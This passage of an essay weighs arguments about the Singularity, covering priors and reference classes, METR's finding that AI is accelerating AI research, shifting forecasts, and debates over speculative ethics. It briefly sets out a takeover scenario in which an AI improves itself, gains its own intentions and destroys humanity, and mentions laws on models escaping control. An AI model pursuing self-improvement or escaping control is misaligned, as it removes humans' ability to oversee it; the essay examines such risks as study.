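The highest figure is about a thousand times the lowest. Proportional growth seems the most sensible choice, because farming and industry were large compared with what came before them. But Alexander's 20% looks too high. A tripling is a fifth of all proportional growth only if the economy has tripled five times, starting from about $500 billion a year. Before farming, perhaps five million people lived on the equivalent of about two dollars a day, for a total output of less than $4 billion a year. The economy has tripled more than nine times since then. That lowers the share to about a tenth and the chance to about 19%, which is still far above 0.07%.

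Alexander was less sure about extinction. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would be alive to see it, so being among them would not be absurdly unlucky. That figure measures how surprised the last generation should be, not how likely the end is, because humanity might have millions of years and trillions of people still to come. He suggested "maybe 7%" for the chance of an apocalypse in one lifetime but admitted that he did not know how to work it out.

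### A traveller from 1910

DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered that by Alexander's method someone alive in the 1810s, the 1860s or the 1910s had just as much reason to think their time was extraordinary. That is true, but they would have been right. The 1810s fell in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, and the 1910s in the middle of the century from 1870 to 1970, which deBoer himself, following the economist Robert Gordon, regards as the period when ordinary life changed most. A person who applied the temporal Copernican principle in 1870 would have expected little to happen in the century that brought electric light, cars, flight and antibiotics.

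DeBoer's argument about the slowdown is better. He imagined bringing an American from 1910 to 1960. The traveller would have left a home with an outhouse and no electricity, in a country where about 15% of babies died in their first year. In 1960 almost every home had plumbing and power, most families had a car, and 2.6% of babies died. A traveller from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of familiar things, and infant deaths down to 0.6%. DeBoer asked why anyone should expect progress to keep accelerating if it has already slowed this much.

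That is a good question for Kurzweil, whose forecast relies on a smooth exponential curve. It is less troubling for someone who expects a sudden break, because farming and industry also followed long periods of slow growth. Some of the slowdown is also because there is less left to improve. Once infant mortality is below one percent, for example, no invention can reduce it by another twelve percentage points.

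### How much evidence is enough

The numbers in this exchange are priors, meaning probabilities assigned before considering the evidence in a particular case. Alexander used the example of being born in Los Angeles, and put the chance at 0.05%. Someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately abandon that estimate.

Bayes' rule explains why. It multiplies the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the sign is a million times more likely to be visible from a window in Los Angeles than from one elsewhere. The odds of being in Los Angeles then go from about 2,000 to 1 against to 500 to 1 in favour.

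A person's prior therefore determines how much evidence they need. Someone who starts from deBoer's 0.033% needs evidence about 3,000 times as likely if a great change is coming as if it isn't, just to reach even odds. For someone who starts from Alexander's 30%, evidence a little more than twice as likely is enough. Four independent pieces of evidence, each seven or eight times as likely if the change is coming, would meet the larger requirement. But news about AI is rarely independent, and ten impressive results from the same few companies may all reflect one underlying improvement.

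This evidence is more like a palm tree outside the window than the Hollywood sign. A palm tree favours Los Angeles over Boston, but it would look the same in Miami. Similarly, rapid progress in AI is more likely if machines are about to start improving themselves without limit, but people would also see it if progress were going to level off in five years.

DeBoer accepted from the start that extraordinary evidence could overturn the prior, and Alexander agrees. They disagree about how low the prior should be and whether anything has happened to overturn it.

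### Two pillars and a list of prophets

By 2025 deBoer relied less on arithmetic. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he claimed that excitement about AI rests on "twin pillars". One is widespread discontent with modern life, which makes people long for something to sweep it away. The other is the tendency of any conscious being to feel that its own time is special. He wrote that he too has to remember that he does not live in a privileged time.

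DeBoer supported this with a list of people who had expected history to split into a before and an after. It included Christians and Muslims awaiting a day of judgement, and the Māori followers of Pai Mārire, who believed that the archangel Gabriel would rid their land of European influence. A Xhosa girl in southern Africa persuaded her people that killing their cattle would drive out the British, and the killing caused a famine. The Jacobins thought that destroying France's old regime would produce a republic of perfect virtue. He observed that people who say this time is different are repeating what all their predecessors said.

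His modern example was the Human Genome Project. He recalled that very clever people had expected it to transform medicine and perhaps end death, and that students had planned careers around it, but said these hopes then went "poof."

The pillars are meant to explain why people believe, so they have the same limits as any theory about motives. The second pillar, the feeling that one's own time is special, has a further problem. If people always feel this way, the feeling cannot explain why forecasters of AI expected faster progress in some years than in others. The list of failures is a different kind of argument, and its strength depends on which cases belong on it.

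### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. DeBoer's is roughly "people who expected a great break in history". Two of his five examples, the Christian and Muslim expectations, have no agreed date, so strictly they cannot have failed. The Jacobins were wrong about virtue but right that they were living through a break in history, since historians still commonly divide European history at 1789. Someone who expects AI to bring paradise could likewise be wrong about paradise but right that AI marks a break in history.

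The class also has no natural size. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next case a one in *n* + 2 chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. With five failed prophets in the class, the Singularity would have a chance of one in seven. If a critic found another 993, the chance would fall to one in a thousand, even though the critic had learned nothing about computers.

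Every prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be left to note one that came true. The record would therefore look the same whether humanity had always been quite safe or had been lucky several times, and Petrov's decision suggests that luck played some part.

Past predictions about technology are a closer comparison for the hopeful forecasts than prophecy is, and deBoer's own essays include both predictions that failed and predictions that came true. The paperless office never came, and he points out that nuclear fusion has been twenty years away for seventy years. But cars and electricity changed daily life as much as almost anyone had predicted. To estimate how often such predictions come true, someone would have to collect them before the outcomes were known and count both the hits and the misses, rather than rely on a list that a sceptic or an enthusiast drew up afterwards.

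The genome case is the most useful of deBoer's comparisons because it was partly a success. Scientists finished sequencing the genome in 2003, as they had said they would, but forecasts about how this would help patients failed. Similarly, AI could do everything its makers promised while work in hospitals and on building sites stays much the same.

The philosopher David Thorstad avoids the problem of choosing a class by examining the mechanism. According to Riley Harris's summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* for the effective altruism forum, Thorstad agrees with deBoer that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but gives specific reasons for thinking this claim extraordinary. One is that easy discoveries come first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the power of their hardware only by spending far more on research, and by one estimate the productivity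 of that research fell eighteenfold. Another is that a single slow component can hold back everything else. Finally, nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by about that factor.

One commenter replied that standard models of economic growth predict an explosion even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and extra output can buy more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had never called this difficulty a decisive obstacle, only one of several reasons for doubt, and that advocates still had to provide an argument strong enough to outweigh them. Another commenter asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the event itself. This question is easier to answer now that researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

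### Dates that passed

Many of the dates advocates predicted have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by 2000. In a 2006 talk, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a positive Singularity was possible within ten years, by about 2016, if people "really, really" tried. Such a condition makes a forecast hard to refute, since anyone can say afterwards that people did not try hard enough.

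These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust precise dates, especially dates about twenty years away, which forecasters of all ages have favoured for decades. They are weaker evidence that the event will never come, just as a month of wrong rain forecasts is weak evidence that it will never rain.

Sceptical judgements have also dated quickly, most clearly in mathematics in 2026. In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts that all the interesting points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those points, and Claude raised the figure to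 67.2%.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week before. The same month, Schneier and colleagues (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. Both were reasonable readings of the evidence, and Schneier's title included the words "at least not yet". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found.

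The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. People are still working to understand the proof. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein drafted with the help of three AI systems relied on thirteen steps that it did not prove.

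### AI research speeds up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines that get better at improving machines, and even a famous proof does not show that this is happening. Until recently there was little such improvement to measure. DeBoer emphasized this in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, where he broke the fearful forecast into four steps: an AI becomes able to improve itself, this makes it superintelligent, it acquires intentions of its own, and it decides to destroy humanity. He wrote that almost no one thought existing models were improving themselves in the necessary way.

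There is now some evidence about the first step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

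The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

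Even so, a company whose AI makes its AI research noticeably faster has the beginnings of the loop that Good described in 1965. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It is unclear whether each speedup would keep leading to another after that. A one-off doubling in research speed would bring advances sooner without making progress explosive, and Thorstad's argument about easy discoveries gives a reason to expect the gains to shrink.

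### Forecasts in late 2026

The finding changed some forecasts within days. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's dates had become only slightly earlier.

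Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

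Forecasters who revise their dates on new data behave better than prophets who explain away a failed prediction. But a forecast that moves by a year or more because of one report with a range as wide as METR's could easily move back. METR published quickly and acknowledged that its model might contain errors, though it doubted they would change the main conclusion.

Others changed their minds because of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an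 intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

These people are partly forecasting different things. A machine could outdo every AI researcher years before machines run farms and care homes. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander forecast such stages separately. He gave a 25% chance that an AI will be capable of 90% of the jobs people do with their minds by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. His median estimate was that it would take another ten years before AI actually does half of them. He also left some probability that he was "fundamentally wrong about everything".

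### Daily life as the test

DeBoer argues in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026) that technology has transformed civilisation only once, between about 1870 and 1970, by changing physical things such as pipes, engines and drugs. AI works on text, images and code, which people already had in abundance. No algorithm has laid a water pipe, he writes, and economic growth has stayed around 2% since ChatGPT appeared.

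If there has been one such transformation instead of two, Alexander's method gives a chance of about 14% per lifetime, not 26%. The point about physical things is stronger. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it was not something people already had in abundance, but it does not meet a physical need such as heating. DeBoer had earlier asked advocates to show him changes as visible as those the car made to the American landscape. By his own account, those changes took up to 25 years after cars went on mass sale. Allowing ChatGPT the same amount of time would give it until the late 2040s.

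In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would stay "normal" for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as saying that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining AGI and the Singularity. This is a sensible way to settle the argument, but the terms are generous to him. According to a list of the conditions by the LessWrong user zeshen, deBoer wins if unemployment is no higher than 18% in February 2029, productivity has grown by no more than 20% over the three years, and several similar limits hold. Productivity could therefore grow by 6% a year, about three times its usual rate, without making him lose.

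Alexander could also expect deBoer to win the bet without changing any of his own views. His June forecasts imply a chance well under 10% that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029. The bet would test the view that an economic upheaval is imminent, but it cannot distinguish between no upheaval and one that comes in the 2030s.

By late 2026 the evidence had nevertheless ruled out the broadest version of deBoer's position, that nothing unusual is happening. In 2025 he said that language models cannot reason and mostly perform "tricks", and that the best bet is that tomorrow will be much like today. A language model has since helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, and AI appears to be shortening the time needed to build its successors. Someone who began with a prior of 0.033% should have raised it a good deal.

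The same evidence does not support several promises often attached to the Singularity. DeBoer calls uploading a "dualist fantasy" because there is no mind separate from the brain, though Kurzweil's patternism does not require one. Still, nobody has copied a human brain into a computer, and AI's ability to prove theorems does not answer Proudfoot's objection about copies. Immortality requires treatments that work in human bodies, but AI has so far contributed research tools and candidate drugs to biology. Testing a treatment meant to extend life by decades would take decades, unless researchers found a reliable way to predict the results.

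Recent progress doesn't confirm a date either. If an AI outperformed every human researcher in 2027 or 2029, that would be a great success for the people who predicted it. But Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 would still depend on whether engineers could build machines small enough to work inside a living brain, and whether people would agree to have them implanted.

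## Reasoning about ethics from imagined futures

DeBoer and Alexander disagreed about how likely a great change is, but both thought the answer should affect what people do. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complains that many ethicists don't ask how likely a change is. They imagine a technology, work out what moral problems it would cause, and treat those problems as urgent. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its promoters promised thought-reading machines, unlimited goods and an end to ageing, much as Kurzweil does.

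### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann criticises arguments that move from a possible technology to a consequence that demands attention now. One example is that if machines can connect directly to brains, they threaten the privacy of our thoughts. Another is that if molecular factories arrive within 20 to 50 years, we need to reorganise the economy for an age of abundance. When they reach the consequence, speakers treat the possibility as fact, which Nordmann calls "foreshortening the conditional".

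His clearest example is about immortality. He gives only the first and last of the sentences below, and the middle two show how someone might get from one to the other.

1. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder.
2. Medical research might conquer ageing.
3. People who hold back this research may therefore be withholding the treatment.
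4. Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed in time is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the opening sentence as "true and perfectly legitimate". It describes a choice people would face if the treatment existed and leaves open what they should choose. By the end, a treatment that might be possible has become one that is practically on its way, and the question of whether withholding it would be murder has become an assertion that it would be. The accusation has also shifted from people who refuse to hand over a working cure to people who doubt that one is coming, who are only making a prediction.

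Nordmann wrote the accusation himself rather than quoting anyone. The closest remark in his paper comes from Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, who saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen later made almost exactly this accusation about AI. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths which the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". People who fear AI can make the same jump, from claiming that a superintelligence might kill everyone to claiming that anyone who works on AI is an accomplice to mass killing.

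Many arguments that begin with an "if" are sound, and Nordmann uses global warming as an example. Someone who hears that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if current trends continue asks whether the trends are real, whether they will continue and what could stop them, rather than debating the ethics of underwater life. These questions are about the present, and scientists can investigate them. Nordmann thinks people who shorten the conditional skip these questions.

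### Foresight, scarcity and sense

Nordmann complains that speculative ethicists present thought experiments as forecasts, often by confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. He doesn't object to thought experiments themselves. Philosophers have always used strange cases, such as Descartes's demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and learned from them without believing them. Nordmann also accepts using the idea of immortality to find out what people want from their lives.

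In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compared his reasoning to that of creationists who want a place in the classroom because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is unfair because Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, not to give it even odds. Bostrom's statement has also held up much better than Nordmann's criticism of it.

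Nordmann also complains that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" and that ethicists waste it on incredible futures. While they worried about machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that change brain activity. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, can relieve tremors and severe depression as soon as it is switched on. It can also alter a patient's mood, which raises questions about who controls the device.

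His remaining complaint is that much talk of improved humans makes no sense. People judge what is better by standards that come from their own limited lives, so he thinks they cannot say what it would mean for humanity as a whole to surpass itself. He asks whether more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King would make the world better, and wonders if a crowd of them would start beating each other up. Enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine whose memory, strength and lifespan engineers can increase separately.

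This is a good objection to Kurzweil's promise that people will multiply their intelligence millions of times, since it is unclear what such a person would want or enjoy. It does not work against the forecast that everyone will die, because people can understand what that would mean without a superhuman point of view.

### Extrapolation and the mind-reading machine

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) turned to the Singularity itself. Like deBoer, he argued that technology changed daily life more in the decades before 1960 than after, using his grandmother as the example. But he mainly objected to extending a trend without asking what produces it. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the power of its chips partly because companies adopted the doubling as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it, while no such plan existed for brains or medicine.

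Nordmann's example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on the subject, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that the trend did not show how to remove this limit. He thought scientists would first have to know far more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes.

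The trend did not even imply the date. If the speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have matched speech in about 2013. If it had instead kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, patients in 2020 would have managed about 22 letters a minute.

Both sides were partly wrong. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but the progress was substantial. The teams achieved it by reading the signals the brain uses to control the speech muscles, without first needing a theory of how the brain produces thoughts.

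Arie Rip, who studies science policy, helped Nordmann develop the complaint about scarcity. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was falling behind nanotechnology. By the time *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) was published, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists had now gone too far ahead of the technology. They were discussing devices that read thoughts instead of less exciting developments such as remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

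They added that ethicists make a technology more credible by discussing it, which is why its most visionary promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate. Worries about the wildest visions can also make people suspicious of harmless research. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to examine the "quality of promises", and complained that hardly anyone had an incentive to carry out reality checks. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, Nordmann wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's claim of exponential growth.

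By 2025, privacy of thought had become a problem for engineers, sixteen years after Nordmann and Rip used mind-reading as their example of futuristic ethics as a distraction. That year a team led from Stanford University reported that brain implants could pick up some sentences that people only imagined saying. To keep the device from revealing private thoughts, the researchers tested a mental password that the user had to think of before it would decode anything. Nordmann and Rip may still have been right about what deserved attention in 2009, but they chose mind-reading because it sounded incredible, which was a poor guide to whether it would become a practical concern.

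### Unlikely disasters

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She agreed that ethicists have limited time but argued that they should spend it on whatever will do the most to bring about what is valuable, rather than choosing problems by how current or likely they are. The problem they choose may already be in the news or may never arise. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, cites Roache's point that pressing issues can be a distraction from more important problems in the future, and adds that a headache today matters less than advanced cancer a year from now.

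Roache also thought that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance when they most need it. Anyone deciding whether to pursue a line of research must imagine where it could lead. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) describes a dilemma they face. Early in a technology's development, people can still change its course but know too little about what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it. An ethicist who waits for certainty will often comment on decisions others have already made.

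Roache's most important argument is that an outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely, provided it would be bad enough. People accept this when they insure their houses against fire. She therefore objected to a version of the precautionary principle that covers only credible threats, because it would leave out some dangers that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

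Nordmann and Rip replied that this overlooks opportunity costs, the value of whatever else people could have done with the same time and money. The two arguments fit together in a small calculation. Preparing for a disaster is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that chance that preparation would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost.

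Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and spending $500 million now would cut its probability by a tenth. The spending pays for itself if the disaster has at least a 0.5% chance of happening. But if the same money could prevent $2 billion of harm from existing technologies, preparing for the disaster is the better choice only if its probability is above 2%. Roache is right that a low probability does not settle the matter, and Nordmann and Rip are right that preparation has to beat the alternatives, but neither point determines in advance which problem should get the money.

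Asteroid defense shows this reasoning at its best. In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) argue that countries need agreements ready for use, and cite the asteroid 2024 YR4. When astronomers discovered it in December 2024, they gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They kept observing it even though it would probably miss, and within about two months they had ruled out the impact. Their concern was not wasted, but they could measure an orbit and calculate the odds, which AI ethicists cannot do for the futures they imagine.

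### Pascal's wager

Roache's argument can go wrong if the loss has no upper limit. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. Evans's story of the mugger who keeps raising his offer parodies this reasoning. In the calculation above, raising the loss from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion lowers the required chance from one in 200 to one in 200,000, and if the loss is infinite, any chance is enough.

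An article in Philosophy Now comes close to this when it says the impact of a large asteroid or comet would have "practically infinite significance", even if unlikely. Taken literally, that would justify spending everything on asteroids, or on volcanoes, or on superintelligence, with no way to decide which should come first.

Tiny probabilities can also support opposite conclusions. Research on preventing a hostile superintelligence might save humanity, but it might also persuade ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and worth building. If someone has made up a one-in-a-billion chance for each outcome, nobody can tell whether the research is protective or dangerous.

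Roache does not have to accept any of this, because her argument works with finite losses and reasonable estimates. Most advocates, like Soares, answer the worry more simply, by denying that the probability is tiny. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5%. That is nearly four times the first estimate for the asteroid, and nobody treated the astronomers' concern as a case of Pascal's wager.

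The 5% figure is an opinion, though, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects. A critic who argues that the true figure is one in a million has to discuss what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which is the examination of present conditions that Nordmann asked for. Advocates whose case rests on a substantial probability need that examination just as much.

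A smaller version of the worry remains for individuals. Even if the risk is 50%, the chance that one researcher or donor will make the difference between survival and extinction is tiny. So is the chance that one voter will decide a national election, yet most people think voting can still be sensible. It would be odd to call every important effort that needs many contributors a mugging.

### Speculation that gives no advice

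Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a position between Nordmann and Roache. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not treat it as applied ethics, which tells people what to do. He calls this speculation explorative philosophy, and its purpose is to find out what people's visions of the future mean and assume.

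Suppose somebody invents a safe pill that makes surgeons more alert. Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* uses a case of this kind to ask whether surgeons would have a duty to take the pill, and whether patients could then expect more of them. We can learn something about professional duties from the answers, but the Royal College of Surgeons could not use them to decide what to put in its guidance today, since that would depend on the side effects, price and reliability of a pill that nobody has made.

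*Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (Ferrari, 2010) lists Grunwald's reasons for studying visions of the future, including that people should prepare for the worst cases and can learn about themselves from what they imagine. The paper also points out that visions have real consequences whether or not they come true. For example, someone who stops paying into a pension because of a forecast has changed their life even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

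Grunwald's rule that speculation should never count as applied ethics is too strict for severe risks. The astronomers who began tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 were acting on an impact that would probably never happen. Their response needed to be proportionate to the evidence, which at first meant more telescope time rather than evacuations.

Rueda reaches a similar conclusion about human enhancement. He reports that its share of attention in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine grew more than any other subject's over recent decades, although poverty and preventable disease look more important. He concludes that philosophers should give it less attention, but does not call for abandoning it. Careers are long, the number of ethicists is growing, and many who write about enhancement also write about vaccines. These facts weaken the claim that every hour spent on the future is taken from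 the present, but do not refute it, because an ethicist still cannot spend the same hour on both.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Nordmann criticized opponents of human enhancement as well as enthusiasts. He thought that long arguments against enhancement also make it look as though it is coming. By this standard, Leon Kass, who warned against immortality, did almost as much as Kurzweil to make it seem credible.

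Two historians of technology have since given this mistake better names. David Brock calls some fears "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have", as opposed to the agonies people actually suffer. For someone who cannot pay this month's rent, a good example is wondering how to fill one's time when machines do all the work.

Lee Vinsel, in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. The critic accepts a company's claims of extraordinary power but calls that power terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel's examples include the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, and the film presents this power as a menace without sufficiently questioning whether the companies have it. A company might not mind such criticism, because it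 makes the product sound valuable to customers.

The charge fits some warnings about AI. A journalist who reports that a new model could end civilisation, based only on an interview with the head of the company that made it, is giving the company free publicity. But agreement between promoters and critics does not show that the critics have been fooled. In 1945 the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the physicists who opposed dropping it on a city agreed about what it could do, and they were right. Good and Vinge also described an intelligence explosion long before anyone had such a product to sell.

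Whether a warning is criti-hype therefore depends on where its evidence comes from. A claim about a model's abilities deserves little trust if it rests on a press release, but a proof that other people have checked is good evidence even if a company benefits from it.

Some fierce critics of the AI industry think that exposing hype is the wrong task. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* (2025), agree that companies and journalists constantly exaggerate. But they say that calling something hype is essentially a technical claim that a tool cannot do what its sellers promise, and that it leaves out what people are using the tool for. They argue that if all the hype vanished, hardly any of the problems would disappear.

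One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for reasons to cancel foreign students' visas. The software will certainly flag the wrong people. They think these mistakes help to silence people, because nobody can be sure of being safe, whereas a critic of hype would call the mistakes a failure. A more accurate system would still threaten free speech.

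They make a similar argument about wages. When an employer tells staff that AI can replace them, the threat may keep wages down even if the AI does the job badly. They compare this to cheap furniture, which took over much of the market although it was worse than what it replaced. Hearing that the technology is overrated does little to help workers whose employer has already bought it.

This is a useful correction to Nordmann and Rip, who hoped that reality checks would return attention to the present. A check can show that a promise is false without improving anyone's life. But Blix and Glimmer go too far when they treat what AI can do as mostly irrelevant. A threat to replace people with a machine that cannot do the work loses its force once customers complain and the employer has to rehire the workers. If the machine can do all of the work, wages could fall much further, and a union would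 need a different plan. Anyone who wants to protect workers therefore has to know whether the machine can do the work.

### Nordmann's tests in 2026

Nordmann worried that if he rejected speculation altogether, he would also reject reasonable forecasts. He argued that people can recognise a reasonable forecast without judging its plausibility, for example by checking whether it is used to justify research that already has funding. If so, it is already affecting the present and is a proper subject for criticism.

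Superintelligence passes this test easily. Ilya Sutskever, formerly the chief scientist at OpenAI, founded a company in 2024 with safe superintelligence as its only goal, and Meta named a division after superintelligence in 2025. American intelligence agencies funded research into psychic spying for about twenty years, so funding does not show that a goal is achievable. But because companies are now trying to build superintelligence, a philosopher who asks what they are trying to build, and by what right, is asking about the present.

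Nordmann's comparison with global warming sets a higher standard, because it requires evidence that the world is heading towards the imagined future. In 2007 he could fairly say that the technologies he discussed depended on breakthroughs nobody knew how to make. By late 2026 METR had measured AI speeding up AI research at one company, and forecasters were arguing about whether that acceleration would continue. These are the questions that Nordmann said people ask about the climate. Superintelligence therefore now has more in common with the flooded Netherlands than with the treatment for ageing, although the evidence is weaker than it is for global warming. Climate scientists can explain their trend with well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory for predicting how much intelligence would result from doubling the speed of research.

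Governments have responded to the possibility of a singularity without assuming that it will happen. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. The European Commission's code of practice for AI developers, from the same year, also covers loss of control. A company can comply with such rules by testing the models it has. The rules still treat disaster as hypothetical, since they require companies to investigate the risk now, not to remedy a disaster that hasn't happened.

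Other parts of the Singularity still fit Nordmann's description of speculative ethics. Nobody knows how to upload a mind, so a legislator would be wasting time drafting a bill of rights for uploaded people. The complaint about intelligibility also applies to life after the Singularity, which by definition nobody can foresee. Philosophers can explore that world in Grunwald's way, but they have no basis for advising anyone on how to run it.

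de Jong offers a practical way to divide the work. She proposes that the kind of ethics people do should depend on how mature a technology is. While it is little more than a promise, they should ask who is making the promise, what it assumes and who would benefit. As it develops, they can say more about its consequences. By this rule, ethicists can already examine in detail what happens when an AI company lets its models do its research. For superintelligence they should mostly ask who gets to decide whether anyone builds it, and who could stop them.

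These questions about power concern companies and governments that exist now, and they overlap with the concerns of people who have no interest in superintelligence. The contrast between an imagined future and a neglected present is therefore less sharp than when Nordmann drew it. His complaint about scarce attention may still hold, because even a credible danger that people discuss sensibly can take too much attention away from people whom existing systems are harming. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens.

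## Superintelligence as a distraction from present harms

Nordmann complained mostly about how ethicists spend their time. Other critics have made similar complaints about newspapers, research budgets and governments. They say that while people worry about superintelligence, existing AI does damage that nobody stops, and some add that the people raising the alarm profit from it. The critics disagree about what this worry displaces, and few explain how it does so.

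### Monsters and furniture

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an early version of the argument in a 2015 essay for Edge, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* He compared the Singularity to rumours that are enjoyably frightening and slightly plausible scientifically, such as the claim that you will die if you sneeze, belch and fart at the same time.

Dennett thought alarm about superintelligence distracted people from the closer danger of handing over control of civilisation to machines that cannot think. Each step towards this makes sense. A calculator is better than pencil and paper, and a navigation system is better than most drivers at keeping track of where they are. Once a diagnostic program is provably more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett feared that people would trust machines with decisions far beyond the machines' competence,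 and would lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

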